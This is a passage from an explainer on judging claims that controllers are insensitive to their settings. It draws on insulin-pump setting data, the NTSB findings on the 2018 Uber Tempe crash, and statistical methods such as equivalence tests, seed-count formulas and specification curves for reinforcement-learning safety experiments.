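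In the largest dataset, users on the recommended settings spent about 94 more minutes a day in range than the average user, and only three more minutes below 70. If the settings caused both differences, the trade is very favourable. It is less favourable in the comparison of children with different targets. Those with a target of 100 spent 35 more minutes a day in range than those with a target of 110, but also 13 more minutes below 70. They averaged 3.6 per cent of their time below 70, close to the recommended maximum of 4 per cent, so a fair number probably exceeded it. Bassi and colleagues note that starting younger patients at 110 may be prudent.

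Lows may vary so little partly because other parts of the pump limit what the settings can do. Castañeda and colleagues explain that automatic corrections aim for 120 whatever target the user has chosen. According to MiniMed's product information, the pump can also suspend insulin when glucose is low or approaching low. This may mask the effect of an aggressive setting, as the shields may do in the simulated glucose controller. Another pump could behave differently. *The role of automated insulin delivery technology in diabetes* reviews data from over 20,000 American users of a rival system, Control-IQ. More aggressive settings were associated with more time in range and, to a lesser degree, more time below it.

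Both recommended values are the lowest the pump allows, so the records can't show how sharply lows would increase at a target of 90.

### Who chooses the tight settings

Doctors tend to choose looser settings when they worry about low glucose, so patients prone to lows are more likely to have a target of 120. Patients on the recommended settings are therefore at lower risk of lows to begin with. This is confounding, because the setting and the outcome are related partly through their shared dependence on the patient.

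Confounding can reverse the apparent effect of a setting. Suppose tight settings add one percentage point to everyone's time below 70, so that patients prone to lows go from 4 to 5 per cent and steadier patients go from 1 to 2. If steadier patients make up 90 per cent of the people on tight settings but only 40 per cent of those on loose ones, the averages are 2.3 per cent for tight settings and 2.8 per cent for loose. Tight settings look safer although they increased lows in every patient. Data from a hundred thousand users would reduce sampling error but not this bias.

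Something similar may explain a result reported in Drug Delivery Business, a trade publication. Among 7,346 European users with a newer sensor, those on the recommended settings had the most time in range (78.8 per cent) and the least time below it (1.8 per cent). A difference between the users seems a simpler explanation than an effect of the settings, though a lower target might reduce lows indirectly, for instance by preventing highs that people then overcorrect.

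There is some direct evidence that the users differ. In the Castañeda study, children on the recommended settings had the pump in automatic mode 96.0 per cent of the time, compared with 90.9 per cent for all children. The first group may be more diligent, though good settings could also make people less inclined to leave automatic mode. *MiniMed 780G system performance in older users with type 1 diabetes* (Smaniotto, 2025) also reports a difference by age among people on the recommended settings. Those aged 56 and over averaged 81.9 per cent of the time in range, compared with 79.7 per cent for younger adults.

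A comparison between countries shows how easily the effect of settings can be overestimated. Bassi and colleagues cite a study in which Polish users averaged 79.1 per cent time in range and other Europeans 73.0 per cent, a gap attributed largely to wider use of the recommended settings in Poland. But at most 20 per cent of Polish users had those settings, against 6 per cent elsewhere. If the settings add seven points for each person who uses them, that 14-point difference in use would raise the Polish average by only about one point. The other five points must come mostly from something else, such as training, patient selection or Polish users choosing settings close to the recommended ones.

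Castañeda and colleagues try to reduce the problem by adjusting for each user's glucose control before automatic mode began, along with several other factors. For users over 15, they estimate that a target of 100 mg/dL increases time between 70 and 140 mg/dL by 2.9 percentage points compared with a target of 110, and by 6.8 points compared with targets of 120 to 150. The adjustment can't account for a doctor's unrecorded reasons for choosing a setting. Their main results also omit the equivalent estimates for time below 70 mg/dL, which a safety curve would need.

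Newer data could provide a rough check on whether the recommended settings look better partly because of who chose them. In MiniMed's *What's driving your Time in Range*, 8,558 of 20,245 users (42 per cent) were on these settings in uploads up to April 2026, compared with about 6 per cent in the Choudhary data. Any advantage that came from who chose the settings should shrink as more ordinary users adopt them. Comparing both periods within the same countries would show whether it has.

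### Changing the settings for the same people

The best way to remove the effect of differences between users is to give each person both settings in random order. Carlson, Sherr and colleagues (2022) did this for the glucose target in *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, a trial with 157 adolescents and adults. According to the review *Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems*, participants used targets of 100 and 120 mg/dL for 45 days each. Time in range was higher at 100 mg/dL.

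The benefit of a target of 100 rather than 120 seems to have been much smaller than the gap between groups of users. Bassi and colleagues report an average time in range of 74.5 per cent for the whole study phase, and 75.4 per cent with a target of 100 and an active insulin time of two hours, with no increase in time below range. If 75.4 per cent is typical of the whole period at 100, the average at 120 must have been about 73.6 per cent, a difference of 1.8 points. The gap between groups in the user data was around seven points, although many of the users with a target of 120 also had longer active insulin times.

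Skyscape's *Improved Glycemic Outcomes With Medtronic MiniMed Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Delivery* (2021) reports similar results from a second crossover trial, in which a lower target gave more time in range with no increase in lows. The trial mainly compared the new system with an older pump, so it is weaker evidence about the target.

The closest evidence on active insulin time comes from Bassi and colleagues, who followed 91 children and young adults before and after a switch to the recommended settings. Most already had a target of 100, so the main change was shortening the active insulin time from three hours to two.

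| | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| 70–180 mg/dL | 71.9% | 75.0% |
| 54–69 mg/dL | 1.63% | 1.71% |
| Below 54 mg/dL | 0.30% | 0.35% |
| Automatic corrections, units per kg a day | 0.14 | 0.18 |

The pump gave more correction insulin, as the example with the fading dose suggests it would, and time in range rose by about 44 minutes a day. The increase in time spent low was tiny and could easily be chance, but patients varied enough that the results are also consistent with a real increase of about half a percentage point, or seven minutes a day.

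Using the same patients removes fixed differences such as age, but two features of the study favour the tight settings. The clinic offered the switch only to patients without hypoglycaemia concerns, and the analysis included only those who kept the new settings throughout. The second restriction is a particular problem for a safety study, since it would exclude anyone who went back to three hours because of lows. Counting everyone who switched, including those who switched back, would fix that problem.

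The trials and the clinic data make it fairly likely that many users could tighten both settings with little extra time below 70. They don't justify doing so for a patient who already has frequent lows. Averages are a poor guide for such patients. In the Choudhary data, 88.4 per cent of users met the goal of spending less than 4 per cent of their time below 70, but nearly 12,000 people didn't. Reporting that share separately for each setting would be more useful than reporting another average.

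### The Tempe crash and a history that kept restarting

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded that the probable cause was that the human operator failed to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) also lists Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor, and describes second by second what the software did.

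The software classified each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane. Whenever the class changed, the software ignored the positions recorded before the change. It assumed that anything in the "other" class was stationary.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
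|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

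By the last row, the sensors had been detecting the woman for 4.4 seconds, but no classification had lasted more than about 1.1 seconds, so the software never had a longer movement history to use. Doubling the maximum history length would have made no difference in this crash, because each change in classification reset the history before it reached the maximum. A sweep of history length could show no effect for the same reason.

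Keeping the position history might not have been enough by itself. When the class stayed the same for a moment, the software used the recent positions but still predicted travel along the lane, because that was the goal it assigned to vehicles and bicycles. The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and even if it had, it had no goal of crossing the road for pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

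### One second without braking

The car's braking rules then made the late recognition much more dangerous. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared or a jerk (the rate of change of deceleration) above 5 metres per second cubed. It then suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It gave no alert when this second began.

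Uber's reason was that sudden hard braking could cause a crash if the sensors mistook a harmless object for a person. The concern had some basis. In 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle hit the Uber car from behind. However, a car travelling at 43 mph covers about 19 metres in a second.

If the danger remained after the one-second suppression period, the car braked hard only if it could still avoid the collision within its limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. In Tempe, suppression lasted from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

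The history rule and the braking rule made each other's effects worse. Each change of class delayed the recognition of danger, late recognition required harder braking, and the need for hard braking triggered the braking rule's delay. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car needed about 41 metres to stop within its own braking limits, so it had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact. If the software had predicted the woman's path correctly 2.5 seconds before impact, the situation wouldn't have counted as an emergency, and the car could have stopped. The software recognised the danger just over a second after that point, and the car did almost nothing.

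The braking rules also interacted with one another. The next table gives rough estimates of the impact speed under different rules if the software had still recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. The estimates assume that the brakes respond instantly, so real speeds would be somewhat higher.

| Braking rules | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| As they were | 39 mph |
| No suppression | Slightly under 39 mph |
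| No suppression, and hard braking allowed even if it can't prevent the crash | 30 to 35 mph |
| Both changes, and a jerk limit of 20 | 22 to 23 mph |

Removing the suppression alone would have achieved little, because the collision was already unavoidable within the braking limits and the software would have chosen a gradual slowdown. Allowing hard braking but keeping the suppression would have left only 0.2 seconds to brake. Someone who replayed the crash, changing one braking rule at a time, might have concluded that none of the rules mattered much. The rules interacted as in the invented table with a dangerous corner, but here the harmful combination was the default.

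The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking could have prevented the crash, but Uber's system switched it off in autonomous mode because the two sets of radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its braking system active and ideal sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

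### What the company changed, and how far the evidence goes

Before Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the object's classification changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber also removed the suppression, raised the jerk limit to 20 and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash. It kept Volvo's emergency braking active and put two people in each car.

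Uber removed the suppression delay gradually, first shortening it to less than a second and testing the effect. This amounts to a small sweep of a safety setting on a real system. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but the new tests took place on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph. Stopping from 45 mph takes more than three times the distance than stopping from 25 mph, so the software has to assess hazards from much further away, where mistakes are more likely. The result is weak evidence that the delay was unnecessary at the speed of the Tempe crash.

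The earlier driving record was large, but it was also weak evidence. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. An attentive operator would normally brake for such a person before the software's mistake had any consequences, so the operator hid the fault, as a shield can hide a bad setting. Uber could have looked for the fault by replaying the sensor data from each takeover and checking what the software would have done next.

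The company replayed the Tempe crash and reported that, with software from September 2018, the car would have classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and begun braking more than four seconds before impact, preventing the crash. The replay is good evidence that the new version handles this situation better, but it can't show which change made the difference, because that version contained all the technical changes and others. Replays are also less reliable the earlier the car's behaviour departs from the recording, since a pedestrian who sees a car slowing may walk differently.

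Replaying the same few seconds of sensor data with every combination of five changes would separate their effects. The changes are keeping the history, allowing for crossings, removing the suppression, permitting hard braking and raising the jerk limit. Testing with and without each change gives 32 versions, which could then run on ordinary drives to count how often each would have braked unnecessarily.

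## Stating and checking a robustness claim

Uber reported no increase in false alarms after shortening its braking delay, but this doesn't show how large an increase its tests could have detected. Claims that a controller is "not sensitive" to its settings or works "without fine tuning" have the same weakness. Anyone who makes such a claim should first decide what result would prove it wrong, then run enough tests to have a good chance of seeing that result if the claim is false.

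### What a testable claim contains

A testable claim needs a range of values, a tolerated change in performance, a tolerated amount of harm, a list of tasks and a confidence level. For the history length of the glucose controller, it might be:

> For history lengths from 4 to 16 steps, with all other settings at their defaults and the shields on, average time in range for the ten virtual adults stays within 2 percentage points of its value at 8 steps, and average time below 70 mg/dL stays under 4 per cent. Each statement has 95 per cent confidence.

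This claim would probably fail at the default setting, where the adults averaged 4.2 per cent of the time below 70. Even with a perfectly flat safety curve it would still fail, because harm would be too high at every setting. The claim therefore needs an absolute limit on harm as well as a limit on change. The binomial bounds used in calibration can check the absolute limit for yes-or-no violations.

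The tolerated change is called the margin. Two percentage points of time in range is 29 minutes a day, and a doctor could judge whether that matters. In *Equivalence Tests*, a guide for psychologists, Lakens (2017) suggests that researchers with no theoretical or practical basis for a margin use the smallest effect their sample size lets them study reliably. This would be a bad rule for safety, because how much extra time out of range a patient can accept doesn't depend on how many seeds the researchers ran. With three seeds per value and a standard deviation of 3 points, the rule would give a margin of roughly 9 points, or more than two hours a day.

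### Why overlapping error bars don't show that a curve is flat

Liu and colleagues plot the average and standard deviation of three seeds at each value. If the standard deviation is 3 percentage points of time in range, the error bars for two values overlap whenever their averages differ by less than 6 points, or 86 minutes a day. Running more seeds wouldn't fix this, because a standard deviation measures the spread between runs, which doesn't shrink as runs are added. Standard errors do shrink, but with three seeds, a bar of one standard error on either side of the measured average includes the true average only about 58 per cent of the time.

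It is better to calculate an interval for the difference itself:

difference ± t × s × √(2/n),

where s is the standard deviation between seeds, n is the number of seeds per value, and t depends on n and the confidence level. With three seeds, t is 2.78 for 95 per cent confidence, so the interval is about ±6.8 points. Even if the two averages were identical, the true difference could be a loss of nearly 7 points. The interval is ±4.4 points with five seeds, ±2.8 with ten and ±1.6 with 30.

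Psychologists often make the same mistake by treating a non-significant difference as evidence of no difference. Lakens found the phrase "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

### Equivalence testing

The null hypothesis in an equivalence test is that the difference is at least as large as the margin, rather than that there is no difference, as in an ordinary significance test. The usual method is a pair of one-sided tests, one to reject a drop as large as the margin and the other to reject a rise that large. If each uses a 5 per cent error rate, this is the same as checking whether the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

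Researchers can combine this with an ordinary test, which checks whether the 95 per cent interval excludes zero. The combination has four possible outcomes. The examples use a margin of ±2 points.

| Measured difference | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.7 to 1.3 | −0.9 to 1.5 | Equivalent, with no detectable difference |
| 1.2 | 0.5 to 1.9 | 0.4 to 2.0 | A real difference, but too small to matter |
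| 3.0 | 1.4 to 4.6 | 1.0 to 5.0 | A real difference that may matter |
| 0.3 | −3.6 to 4.2 | −4.4 to 5.0 | Undetermined |

The first and last rows have the same measured difference, but only the first supports a claim of robustness. Most sweeps with three seeds would fall in the last row. Lakens's textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* gives an example in which two groups differ by 0.32 on a mood scale and the margin is 0.5. The result is undetermined with 15 people in each group, but with 200 and the same averages, the difference is real and too small to matter.

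The number of seeds needed at each value is approximately

n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² / δ²,

where σ is the true standard deviation between seeds and δ is the margin. z₁ is 1.645 for a 5 per cent error rate. z₂ depends on the power, which is the chance of showing equivalence when the two values really are equivalent, and is also 1.645 for a power of 90 per cent. With a standard deviation of 3 points and a margin of 2, the answer is 49 seeds per value. Halving the margin to 1 point raises it to 195.

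Even 49 seeds per value is optimistic, because the formula assumes that the true difference is exactly zero. If the difference is 1 point, which is still within the margin, the experiment needs about 154 seeds per value. But a safety claim often needs only one of the two tests. It is fine if a shorter history reduces lows, so the experiment only has to rule out an increase. This non-inferiority test needs 39 seeds per value instead of 49.

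A claim about a whole range must hold at every tested value, so if the experimenter compares four other values with the default, all four comparisons must pass. No correction for multiple testing is needed, because if the claim is false, at least one value is outside the margin, and its comparison has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. But requiring all four to pass makes a true claim harder to establish. The experiment needs up to 68 seeds per value for a 90 per cent chance that all four comparisons pass.

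*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) re-examines a comparison of two ways to train an image model, with two runs of each. The scores differed by less than 0.006 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the equivalence margin was 0.01. The test didn't show equivalence, but with so few runs it had only about a 3 per cent chance of doing so. Knopov and Shvai estimate that 12 runs per method would raise that chance to 80 per cent if the methods were truly equal.

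That estimate is very uncertain because the standard deviation comes from only four runs. The approximate 95 per cent interval for the required number of seeds runs from 4 to 3,542. Knopov and Shvai therefore recommend running a pilot experiment, then calculating the number from an upper confidence bound on the variance instead of the estimate. They also advise against using the formula to justify fewer than five runs. With five pilot runs at each of two values, the 95 per cent upper bound on the standard deviation is about 1.7 times the estimate, which nearly triples the required number of seeds.

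Detecting a difference takes almost as many seeds as showing equivalence. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, gives calculated seed counts per configuration: 16 to detect a gain of 5 percentage points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. These figures are consistent with a standard deviation of about 5 points.

### Rare bad runs

The equivalence formula concerns averages and works best when results are roughly normally distributed, which safety results often aren't. Patterson and colleagues trained DQN on a small navigation task in which about 5 per cent of runs did extremely badly. At that rate, the chance of seeing none of these failures is 86 per cent with three runs and 60 per cent with ten. Without them, the average looks too good and the variation too small. About 20 runs were enough for reliable intervals in this example.

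Patterson and colleagues recommend describing individual runs with tolerance intervals, which estimate the range that covers a chosen share of all runs. A simple one-sided version uses the worst run. With 29 seeds, an experimenter can say with 95 per cent confidence that at least 90 per cent of future training runs will do no worse than the worst one so far. With three seeds, at the same confidence level, that share falls to 37 per cent. Reporting the worst of three runs is still better than leaving it out, but it gives little indication of how bad the next one could be.

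### When pairing seeds helps

Experimenters can often reduce the number of runs by using the same seeds at every value and analysing the difference within each seed. If one virtual patient has an unusually difficult fortnight, both versions of the controller face it, and much of its effect cancels out. The variance of the average difference is

2σ²(1 − ρ) / n,

where ρ is the correlation between the results of the two versions across seeds. With a correlation of 0.7, the 49 seeds per value fall to about 15 pairs. With a correlation of zero, pairing makes almost no difference, and with a correlation of −0.3 the experiment needs 64 pairs.

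Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured these correlations in an economic simulator that learns tax policies with and without a basic income. Across 22 shared seeds, they ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. For one outcome, income per person, pairing made the interval about ten times narrower. These results come from one simulator and one kind of change, so robot experiments may not benefit as much. In the RE-SAC sweeps on Ant, some controllers learned to run and others didn't. Pairing would help there only if the same seeds tended to succeed at different settings, which a small pilot could check.

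Using the same seed number doesn't guarantee the same conditions. Patterson and colleagues describe two agents with different network sizes that share one random generator. The larger network uses more random numbers when it starts, so the two agents begin in different places. Adding a sixth critic to the glucose controller could likewise change the patient's sensor noise. Giving the controller and the environment separate generators prevents this.

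Pairing should work especially well for a threshold that acts only at decision time, because testing the same trained controllers at every threshold cancels out most of the random variation from training.

### Choosing the range

Patterson and colleagues suggest starting with powers of two for settings that span a wide range, such as learning step sizes. Powers of two would also suit history length, with values of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps. A risk threshold between 0 and 1 needs evenly spaced values, plus extra values near the default and above it, where harm is likely to increase.

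The sweep should continue outwards until performance falls, harm rises, or the values become ones nobody would use. Finding a drop shows where the plateau ends and that the experiment could detect a drop. If time in range is the same with a history of one step as with eight, the setting may not affect the controller at all. For a real machine, harmful settings can be tested safely only in a simulator.

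Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, give a reason to doubt claims that a setting doesn't matter. They swept settings of three standard algorithms on a range of tasks, with five seeds per value. The worst value performed within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 cases. The settings in the other cases may not all need fine tuning, because the ranges included poor values. Performance mostly fell gradually as settings moved away from their best values, which is encouraging for anyone who has to leave gaps between tested values. But they measured reward, and harm may not change as smoothly.

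### Keeping the search for a best score separate

A sensitivity study and a search for the best score can use the same runs, but they serve different purposes. Suppose nine values of a setting are equally good, and each is tested with three seeds whose scores have a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of the nine averages will typically be about 2.6 points too high, so the experimenter has to test that value again with fresh seeds.

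Eimer and colleagues show that settings can do much worse on new seeds than on the seeds used to tune them. On a task of swinging up a two-part pendulum, an automatic tuner using one seed found settings with an average penalty of 71 in tuning and 341 on new seeds. Using ten tuning seeds didn't help that tuner, and its penalty on new seeds was 465. Simple random search with three tuning seeds did much better on new seeds, with a penalty of 99, compared with 88 in tuning.

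In 10,000 simulated experiments, *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that choosing settings with three seeds instead of 100 made the conclusions more variable. Keeping tuning seeds separate from evaluation seeds takes very little work. *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds 100,000 to every tuning seed so that none can match an evaluation seed.

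Fresh seeds give a fair score for the chosen value, but they don't show whether it was the right choice. To check that, Patterson and colleagues suggest repeatedly resampling the original runs at each value and picking the best value each time. If the winner keeps changing between 4, 8 and 16 steps, there is no good evidence that 8 is best. This may help a robustness claim, because it could mean that the three values perform about equally well.

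Their attempt to reproduce a well-known comparison on HalfCheetah shows what readers lose when a paper omits such details. With 30 runs instead of the original five, soft actor-critic earned less on average than published and varied more. Its average came close to the published one after they added an initial period of random actions, which was in the software but not in the paper. The results matched better still when they kept only the best five of the 30 seeds. This shows how much selecting seeds can change a result, though it doesn't prove that the original researchers did so.

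### Specification curves and multiverse analysis

Researchers also choose how to analyse their results, and several options may be defensible. Someone comparing history lengths of 4 and 8 steps could measure time below 70 or below 54, study adults or adolescents, report the average patient or the worst one, count failed training runs as worst cases or leave them out, and run the tests with the shields on or off. These five choices give 32 possible analyses. A researcher who tries several and publishes the most reassuring one may not realise that this is selective.

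A multiverse analysis runs every defensible combination of analysis choices and reports all the results. A specification curve plots those results from the lowest estimate to the highest and marks below each one the choices that produced it. If the measures have different units or margins, the plot can show each change as a multiple of its margin.

Suppose shortening the history increases harm by less than the margin in 26 of the 32 analyses. The increase is larger in the other six, which all measure harm to the worst patient with the shields off. A paper could truthfully report any one of the 26 and conclude that history length doesn't matter. The full curve shows that the conclusion depends on the shields, at least for the worst patient. The curve differs from a joint experiment, which tests for interactions between the controller's own settings.

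The calculation often takes little computing time. In this example, the same runs can supply results for both glucose levels, both summaries and both treatments of failed runs, so four sets of runs are enough for all 32 analyses.

The method makes selective reporting harder, but someone still has to decide which choices are defensible. Adding many harmless variations would make a worrying result look like an exception. Publishing the list of choices before running the experiment helps guard against this. The analyses also share data, so a result of 26 out of 32 doesn't mean the claim has an 81 per cent probability of being true. For safety, the median of the curve matters less than the analyses at its harmful end.

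### A reporting table

Eimer and colleagues observed in 2023 that many reinforcement-learning papers didn't explain how their settings were chosen. They ask researchers to report the tuning seeds, the test seeds and the exact selection procedure. A robustness claim about safety also needs to include the violations, the worst run and the nearest failure, meaning the closest tested value at which the controller breaks its stated limit.

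A paper could report each setting in one row of a ten-column table. Here is the row for the glucose controller's risk threshold, with the columns listed vertically.

| Column | Entry for R_max |
|---|---|
| Setting | Risk threshold, default 0.25 |
| Kind | Preference setting |
| Range tested | Plotted, but not listed in the text |
| How the default was chosen | By hand; **procedure and data not reported** |
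| Tuning budget | **Not reported** |
| Seeds | Three per value (42, 123 and 456); **no separate tuning seeds reported** |
| Return | Time in range at the default: 82.0% for adults, 71.6% for adolescents |
| Violations | Time below 70 at the default: 4.2% for adults, 11.2% for adolescents; higher thresholds can increase it substantially |
| Worst run | **Not reported** |
| Nearest failure | **Not reported** |

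The nearest acceptable threshold would be just as useful to know, since the default misses the 4 per cent guideline in both age groups. The tuning budget is also unreported, which matters because a default chosen after two attempts on other patients deserves more trust than one chosen after 50 attempts on these patients.

The standard deviations in the main results are also ambiguous. Liu and colleagues say that error bars show variation between seeds, but the results table describes averages over ten patients. A reader needs to know which applies before using those figures to plan an equivalence test. The row should also have a note that the shields were on.

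The researchers could fill in most of the missing entries without running new experiments. They presumably know how they chose 0.25, and the worst run is in their logs.

### Is this too expensive?

Testing five values with 49 seeds each takes 245 training runs for a single setting. For the glucose controller, this would take about four days on a laptop if the reported 144 seconds covers one patient. The same test would be prohibitive for a controller that takes a day to train. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, estimates that reliably finding the best algorithm can take hundreds or thousands of seeds per task, and recommends narrower experiments that test a specific explanation.

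Patterson and colleagues are stricter, arguing that a laboratory that can afford only one rat should do different research instead of publishing a study of one rat. This is reasonable advice for a scientist choosing a project, but less useful to an engineer who has already built a surgical robot and must decide whether to switch it on. The engineer can still make a smaller claim, such as "We found no difference, and the data rule out a loss of more than 7 points." This requires no extra runs and is far more informative than "not sensitive".

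When the number of runs is limited, the results of Omi and colleagues suggest that it is often better to try many values before repeating a few of them. If performance changes smoothly, the experimenter can also fit one line through all the results. With seven seeds at each of seven history lengths, from 1 to 64 steps, the 90 per cent interval for the total change along the line is about ±2.2 points. This takes 49 runs in all, instead of 49 at each value. But a line can hide an abrupt change or a dip in the middle, so this approach suits performance better than harm.

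For a risk threshold on expensive hardware, a reasonable small design would be:

1. Sweep a wide range in a simulator, and choose three thresholds for the real machine: the default, the loosest threshold an operator might use, and one in between.
2. Train five controllers and test each of them at all three thresholds, without retraining.
3. Use the same eight starting conditions each time, and vary the order of the thresholds so that wear or a fading battery doesn't affect one more than the others.
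4. Stop testing a threshold after the first serious violation, and report it as a failure.
5. Record near misses, such as the smallest distance to a person, as well as violations.

This takes 120 trials. The sample size for comparing thresholds is five, the number of controllers. Suppose the increase in time spent too close to a person varies between controllers with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If the average increase across the five controllers is zero, the experiment rules out a true increase of more than about 1 point with 95 per cent confidence. For a setting such as history length, each value would need its own five controllers, and the benefit of pairing would be less certain.

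If a hospital plans to install one particular trained controller, it can run all 120 trials on that controller, but it would have to repeat the test after any retraining. Whether the trials cover one controller or several, the design can't show that serious harm is rare. Forty trials at one threshold with no violations, even if independent, would be consistent with a violation rate of about 7 per cent.
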